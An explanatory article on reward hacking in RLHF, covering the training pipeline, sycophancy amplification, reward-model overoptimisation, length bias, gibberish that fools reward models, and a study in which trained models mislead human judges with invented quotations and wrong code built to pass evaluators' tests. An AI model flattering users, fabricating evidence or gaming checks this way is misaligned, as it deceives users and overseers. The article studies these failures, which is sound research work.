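# Reward hacking of human feedback in deployed AI systems

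## How human approval becomes a reward, and what counts as hacking it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that score highly on a signal derived from people's judgements or reactions. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a very large body of writing, much of it taken from the web. A pretrained model has wide knowledge but little grasp of how to answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then rambles about governors, senators and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a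 model that went through RLHF and related training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns those choices into a number that a computer can maximise. This number is a proxy reward, the signal that training optimises in place of what the developer wants.

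Reward hacking is scoring well on a training or evaluation signal by means that do not serve the signal's purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The program circled in a lagoon, knocking down the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. In RLHF the reward comes from human approval, and an answer can win approval by being long, confident or flattering as well as by being right. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users to an extreme degree.

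### The training pipeline

Researchers adapted the method to language models in stages. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a model to their choices, and trained a language model to score highly on it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the three-step recipe they used at OpenAI to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. Most later work starts from that recipe.

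The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers questions instead of continuing them, and the later stages build on it.

Next the contractors compared answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of the form "this one is better than that one". Ouyang and colleagues then fitted a reward model to the pairs. A reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a single score r for a response, and the standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

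P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) gives the equivalent form σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made or, equivalently, minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

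In the last step the language model itself changes. In this role it is the policy, π, seen as a distribution over possible responses. The policy answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Left to run freely, this drifts into strange text. Developers therefore subtract a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model π₀, so that training maximises

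expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when the policy often gives responses that the starting model would almost never have given. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Overoptimization means training past the point where a rising proxy reward still brings better results by an independent standard. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains more fully that the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

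The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues derive from earlier work:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Real training only approximates this, since reward models learn from limited data and the algorithms stop early, but the formula shows that training favors higher-reward responses, and does so more strongly as β shrinks.

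Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, to train the policy directly on the comparisons. This method pursues the same objective, so a bias in the comparisons still reaches the policy. Training recipes have grown much longer since InstructGPT. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training that include both RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and he reports that most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty.

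### A small bias, optimised

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. The model can give a candid answer with quality 0.8 and agreement 0.2 (it finds fault with the plan), or a flattering answer with quality 0.5 and agreement 0.9. The developer wants quality. The raters care about quality too, but agreement also sways them, so the proxy reward is quality plus 0.6 times agreement. The candid answer therefore scores 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92, and the flattering answer scores 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04.

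The gap is 0.12, and by the Bradley-Terry formula simulated raters with these scores prefer flattery 53% of the time. Anyone looking through their choices would see people who are nearly indifferent. Now train a policy that starts out giving each answer half the time:

| | Share of flattering answers | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
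| β = 0.1 | 77% | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.05 | 92% | 1.03 | 0.52 |

At β = 0.1, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 11. (At β = 1, the policy would flatter exactly as often as the raters prefer it, 53% of the time, and any smaller β exaggerates their preference.) The reward model in this example has recovered the raters' preferences perfectly, yet optimisation has turned a slight preference for flattery into near-constant flattery, raising the proxy reward while lowering quality.

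Whether training makes the policy more or less candid depends on the numbers. If agreement had carried a weight below about 0.43, the candid answer would have scored higher and the same training would have made the policy more candid, even though the raters still favored agreement. The result also depends on which answers are available. A third response as good as the candid one but kindly worded, with agreement at 0.8, would score 1.28 and beat both. Such an answer may not exist when the user is simply wrong about a fact.

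Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They study the case where a prompt reveals a false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement with the false belief becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can make agreement more common even when correcting responses have the higher average reward. The effect shrinks if the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has little to reweight.

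Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, but favoured correction on most prompts. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to agree, and spontaneous agreement may look different. But the reward models' preferences also affected sycophancy when a model answered freely. Shapira and colleagues drew several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure known as best-of-N. Drawing more answers raised the rate of sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and lowered it on the others.

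### What makes it a hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, at least one move within the set raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans houses. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards only work in the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If the owner rewards work in both the attic and the bedroom, and the robot can only choose which rooms to clean,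 the proxy is still incomplete but it is safe, because no switch from one choice of rooms to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The business-plan example is hackable, as the first two rows of the table show.

This standard is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies alike. Language models sample their outputs at random, so by this definition practically any proxy for human wishes is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call the definition conservative because it counts a pair as hackable whenever a harmful change of policy exists, even if training would never make that change.

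Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a rival definition that is closer to something observable. They start from a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimising the proxy drives true reward below what the base policy achieved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict. It also fits how developers work, because developers don't ship a reward that was useless from the start. In the business-plan case, quality falls below the starting level, from 0.65 to 0.57. But the raters' scores and quality rank the two answers in opposite order, so the case meets this definition only if the scores correlate with quality over the rest of the prompts.

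Neither formula is enough to classify a given bad behaviour in a product, because no one can measure true reward there. Three explanations other than reward hacking can fit the same observed behaviour.

An honest error, such as misstating a date the model never learned, is not reward hacking, because the mistake earned the model no extra reward. Shapira and colleagues draw this line by excluding "competency failures", errors that occur even when the user has signalled no opinion. Evaluators can test for the difference by asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken view attached. An error that appears only with the user's view attached suggests that the model had learned the correct answer.

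Another case is a bias that the raters, or the people instructing them, knowingly endorse. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". If a model from that training complies with a harmful request, it is doing what its trainers asked for at the time. The same is true of some of the refusals that annoyed users in 2023, a period for which Lambert puts much of the blame on developers' own safety guidelines. Llama 2's chat model refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process is a borderline case, because no guideline can have been meant to protect Linux processes. Whether such behaviour counts as a hack depends on whose purpose one has in mind. A company, for example, may be content with warmth that its users, on reflection,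 would rather do without.

The last is a habit learned in pretraining. Text on the web contains plenty of flattery, so a model may flatter before any human has rated it. Under the solution formula, training doesn't change the relative odds of two answers that earn the same reward. If flattering and non-flattering answers earned the same reward, a model that began by flattering 90% of the time would still do so afterwards, and the reward would not be the cause. To attribute flattery to the reward, one has to compare the model before and after training, or show that the reward favours flattery. Mixed cases are common. A policy that flatters 10% of the time at the start would reach 27% under the rewards above at β = 0.1, and the reward would have caused only the increase.

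*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls reward hacking an "emergent consequence" of optimising a policy against a simplified version of what people want. "Emergent" here means that the behaviour arose from optimisation without anyone specifying it. Flattery is emergent if a model learns it because the reward happens to favour praise, but not if the model was instructed to praise every user. Emergent behaviour can be exactly predictable, as the results in the table above were, and calling it emergent implies nothing about what the model intends. Even when researchers build a flawed reward on purpose, the hack is emergent if the policy found it in training, but not if they trained the policy on examples of the hack.

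### Who or what gives the reward

Paid raters are the original source of approval, and their judgement is itself only a proxy for the user's. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what a user wanted. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such work.

Raters are slow, so a reward model replaces them during training, which opens a second gap, between what raters prefer and what the model scores highly. An answer can exploit the raters themselves, as in the business-plan example, where people do tend to prefer the flattering version. Or it can exploit only the reward model. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens, which no rater would prefer, because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. More or better comparisons can fix this second kind of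 failure, but in the first kind they would only record the raters' exploitable preferences more accurately. Lambert also separates both from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may still score well on new prompts, because the fault lies in the proxy used to score them.

User reactions come from the people the product is for. They include ratings and what Lambert calls implicit feedback, such as asking for another answer, closing the tab or writing an angry reply. Users won't misread their own prompts as a stranger might, but they may be more inclined to favour answers that flatter them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people favour responses that match their own beliefs. They did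 not test this, but if they are right, user reactions are the feedback source most prone to sycophancy, because the person judging the answer is always the one who wrote the prompt.

Some training replaces the human judge with an AI grader, usually another language model. Wang and colleagues observe that the training target is then one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and preferences.

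The reward can also come from a program that runs tests on computer code or checks the final answer to a sum. This programmatic reward involves no human judgement of the output, so flattery does not raise it. The policy can still pass the check without doing the task as intended, by guessing the right answer and inventing the reasoning, or by altering the tests. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in such a reward as a failure of specification, whereas a bias in a reward learned from people reflects what those people preferred. Cases from coding and computer use are therefore a contrast to hacking of human feedback and should be labelled separately, even where the behaviour looks similar.

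### Where and when a hack turns up

Evidence of hacking comes from three settings, and they differ in what they can prove.

- In a laboratory demonstration, researchers set up the model, the reward or the users themselves. They can switch the suspected cause on and off.
- In a test of a released model, researchers send their own prompts to a model that a company has already shipped. The behaviour belongs to a real product, but the researchers usually know little about the training behind it.
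- An in-market occurrence is a hack observed in a product while real customers use it for their own purposes. Often only the developer holds the records that could explain it.

People may notice a hack somewhere other than where the model learned it. Most chatbots finish training with raters and reward models before they reach the public, so a flattering habit that customers discover in the first week was there before release. Ouyang and colleagues took some care to keep training separate from deployment. Their prompts came largely from customers trying out earlier models on a test page, contractors made the judgements, and the researchers used no data from customers who had built the models into working products.

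In training on live use, the developer updates a deployed model from its users' reactions and then serves the updated version to them, so the same people supply the reward and receive the results. The model can then learn a hack after launch that no earlier test could have caught. A common intermediate practice is to collect users' reactions to one version and use them to train the next. The new version can still learn a hack from those reactions, but it does so before its own release, when the company can test for it.

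## Controlled experiments on overoptimising a reward model

Studying overoptimisation requires checking the reward model against an independent standard at many points during training. Human judgement is the obvious standard, but it is expensive because detecting small changes in quality takes many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward.

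The gold model Gao and colleagues used was an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell.

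### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score R, counted from the starting model's average:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score improves early on, and β reflects how fast the improvement wears off. This β is fitted to the measurements and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also usually written β.

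Take the best-of-N formula with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.1. At d = 2.5 the gold score is 2.5 × (1 − 0.25), or about 1.9. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, is back to 1.9 at d = 7.5, and reaches zero at d = 10, where all the optimisation has left the policy no better than it started. The policies at d = 2.5 and d = 7.5 are equally good by the gold standard, but the second has a much higher proxy score, so a developer who saw only the proxy would choose it. In general the peak lies at d = α/2β and the score returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve comes down more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. (It can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

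For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of responses. This is about 6 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on their formula using data up to N = 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000, so the larger run tested a prediction. Best-of-N moves the policy only a short distance, and reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, but it needs more KL divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so the same distance has different effects on the gold score under the two methods.

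### What moves the peak

With the policy and data held fixed, larger proxies did better. β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, which raised the peak. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

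Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down once models can actively manipulate a reward model.

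Most surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that, for a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. It only made the policy settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping the run earlier would have done. On this evidence, the penalty limits overoptimisation but does not steer the policy towards better answers. They caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

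They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They rebuilt the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. The reasoning behind it is fairly intuitive. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. No method of training can get more out of the data than that. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 3.03 to 3.39, so ten times the labelling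 buys about 12% more improvement, provided the policy may also move further.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and related methods. According to Wang and colleagues, the decline in these methods can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

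### What the policy exploits

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent random error, and the gold score and the error vary equally. Then a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average on gold, because the other point is error. Noise like this makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't make it fall, at least if the errors are well behaved. Gao and colleagues attribute actual falls mainly to the policy producing responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen this in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, where policies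 gave very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical forums (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Singhal and colleagues then grouped answers of similar length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group. Improvement at equal length accounted for 2% of the total rise on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and longer answers accounted for the rest.

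They also removed the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for normal RLHF. On the dialogue data, it won 64%, against 63%. The judges were language models, which may be biased towards longer answers. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% on WebGPT, and those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policy.

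*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. A correlation between length and reward is therefore a problem only to the extent that it exceeds what the extra detail is worth, and nobody has a reliable measure of that.

Public votes have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms to that fit for differences in length and formatting, to separate their effects from each model's score. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. If two models were otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit advantage on the normalised length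 scale would win about 56% of votes. Optimisation can exaggerate a slight preference like this. With style controlled, the first-place model kept its position, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. There is some evidence about the cause for Llama 4, because LMArena said in April 2025, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". For the other models, the rankings show what voters like and which models supply it, but not whether the models learned to do so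 from training on approval. Both analyses are also observational. Careful reasoning, for instance, makes an answer both longer and better, so a statistical control for length would remove some of the credit for real quality.

Experimenters can establish the causal link by adding biased examples to the training data themselves. *From Lists to Emojis* describes models of human preference that favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and reports that biased examples produce a significant bias even when they make up less than 1% of the training data.

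### Gibberish that scores highly

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for high-scoring responses that no reader could mistake for an answer. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models. They had a language model write a response, replaced every token with another according to a fixed random scheme, and gave the scrambled text to the reward model. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the scrambled text's score.

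Before this training, the scrambled text scored −18 on average. Afterwards it scored +43.8, compared with +17.5 for answers written by GPT-5, and all 800 test responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. One response, to a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, consisted of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. Random tokens scored −3.4 and never beat GPT-5, so the reward model has specific flaws, which a search can find using only the score, rather than a general tendency to rate nonsense highly. A second reward model, built on Qwen, failed in a similar way.

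Ordinary RLHF is unlikely to produce such gibberish, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, and a chatbot practically never produces text like this. Zhang and colleagues got around this by scrambling fluent writing into gibberish before the reward model saw it, and they also switched off the KL penalty. Their result still shows that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise against. The benchmark tests the reward model on ordinary answers, and the failures appear when a policy moves away from those. Zhang and colleagues suggest fixing these particular blind spots by adding such gibberish to the reward model's training data as examples of bad responses. This would presumably work, but they did not test it.

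### A real training run

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a model it released to the public, is one of the few published accounts by a developer of what went wrong in training. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used a programmatic reward and avoided learned reward models, because it had found them prone to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Open-ended requests can't be checked this way, so for those it trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preferences came from an AI grader, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and kept chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset.

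DeepSeek still saw reward hacking. An appendix plots the helpfulness reward rising during training while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

This resembles the laboratory pattern and occurred in the training of a commercial product, but the evidence is weaker. DeepSeek shows one plot and did not check the answers against human judgement. The helpfulness reward was also not meant to measure programming skill. A model can lose some of that skill by specialising in pleasant conversation, even if its conversation really does improve. The plot is therefore consistent with reward hacking but does not prove it.

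### Remedies

One popular idea is to train several reward models and trust them only where they agree. Reward models fitted to the same data can differ widely on unfamiliar responses, so taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, should discourage a policy from exploiting any one model's quirks. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in the set-up of Gao and colleagues, both with clean labels and with 25% of them corrupted to imitate disagreement among human raters, and found that it helped in both cases. However, an ensemble only catches errors its members don't share. If the raters liked long answers, every member will have learned to score them highly. Recent evidence is scarce. Aouad and colleagues still list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation, but they rely on earlier work for this, and their own experiments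 are about data and distance.

Early stopping has more evidence behind it. The KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping in Gao and colleagues' runs, and DeepSeek stopped early with its 400-step limit. Knowing when to stop is difficult. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pM), where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. This is a useful guide to how the budget should grow with more data, but p is a theoretical quantity that a developer can't simply look up. A limit found on one model also doesn't carry over to the next. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared KL-penalised training with a variant that rewards varied output and has no starting model to stay close to. The penalised runs were stable. In the variant, models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted without immediate collapse, while one with 2.8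 billion overoptimised severely at a similar KL divergence. In practice, a developer needs some outside measure of quality to tell when it has peaked, but the reward model was meant to replace such measures because they are expensive.

Developers can also pause training, collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula and simplifying assumptions to calculate that splitting a run of distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, where β is the coefficient from that formula. They did not test this result. Repeating the process would not remove biases that the raters themselves hold.

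Singhal and colleagues tried several fixes aimed at length alone, and none worked on all three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 to 120 tokens, but the judges then preferred the normal RLHF answers 55% of the time. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the reward model's correlation with length on WebGPT, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, not far above guessing. Another intervention halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. In tests reported in *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward scores still correlated with length at roughly 0.27 to 0.37. A correction meant to reduce this bias made no significant difference in two of the tests and raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 in a third.

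### The gold standard is a model

All of the curves above depend on the gold model being right. Researchers usually make it much larger than the proxies, to mimic how human preferences are more complicated than a reward model can capture. But the gold model and the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiment shared the GPT-3 architecture, and reward models with a common background may make the same mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so the exploit looks like an improvement. The 70-billion-parameter model that Aouad and colleagues used is a better stand-in for people, but the same objection applies. The gibberish results also suggest that a gold model's scores may not mean much on very strange text.

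The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If raters prefer flattering answers and the gold model has learned that preference, the gold score will keep rising, without a peak, as the policy flatters more.

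## Experiments in which models learn to win people's approval

A gold model can reveal that a policy is exploiting its proxy reward, but testing whether a policy exploits people requires human judges and tasks with known correct answers. Researchers can then count how often the judges approve of something wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 45 people, who spent about 150 hours judging answers and computer programs. Most earlier studies had shown policies exploiting an automatic score, often with output that any reader would reject. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on an automatic score could also raise people's approval while correctness stayed the same.

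### Two tasks with known answers

The first task was question answering on QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers.

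Wen and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that already imitated answers and arguments from an earlier study, and trained it further by reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. The task-specific one predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one predicted the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena.

The programming task came from APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, but training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely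 than the full set of tests did (0.49). Because the reward was programmatic, this training resembles that of coding agents, although people judged the results.

Wen and colleagues hired 35people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers in the question-answering task. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

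| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from one version having faced harder questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

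Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors when judging the model's output after RLHF than before, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. They also put in no less effort. They used their full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models did get better at the task, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

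Nobody can make these comparisons after a product incident, because customers' questions rarely come with a verified answer and customers do not judge the old and new versions blind.

### What the persuasive errors looked like

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before training and looked authoritative after it. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with what looked like quotations, with many figures for the gains to the British and Australian economies. One evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked them.

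The model's arguments also became more consistent after RLHF. Before, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, a mistake that was easy to catch. Afterward, it stuck to its choice, and when it confused cause and effect, the error was harder to spot.

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, yet it was the only one to pass every test the evaluator tried. The trained model divided its code into fewer separate functions and used more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators struggled to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs were good at passing. The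 trained model also made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Earlier researchers had built this kind of probe to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. It distinguished the sleeper agent's bad programs from its good ones almost perfectly. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it. A detector that works on a behaviour researchers have implanted may therefore fail on one that a model picked up in training.

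### A challenge to the reward set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute Wen and colleagues' presentation of their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. They had planned to build on the study, but when they reran its question-answering code with the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

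Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, and in 86 to 89% of cases it judged that they did not. The reward models never received the story, only the question, the two options and the policy's argument. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and because the reward model couldn't recognise it either, training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

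Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish verified from unverified quotations. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

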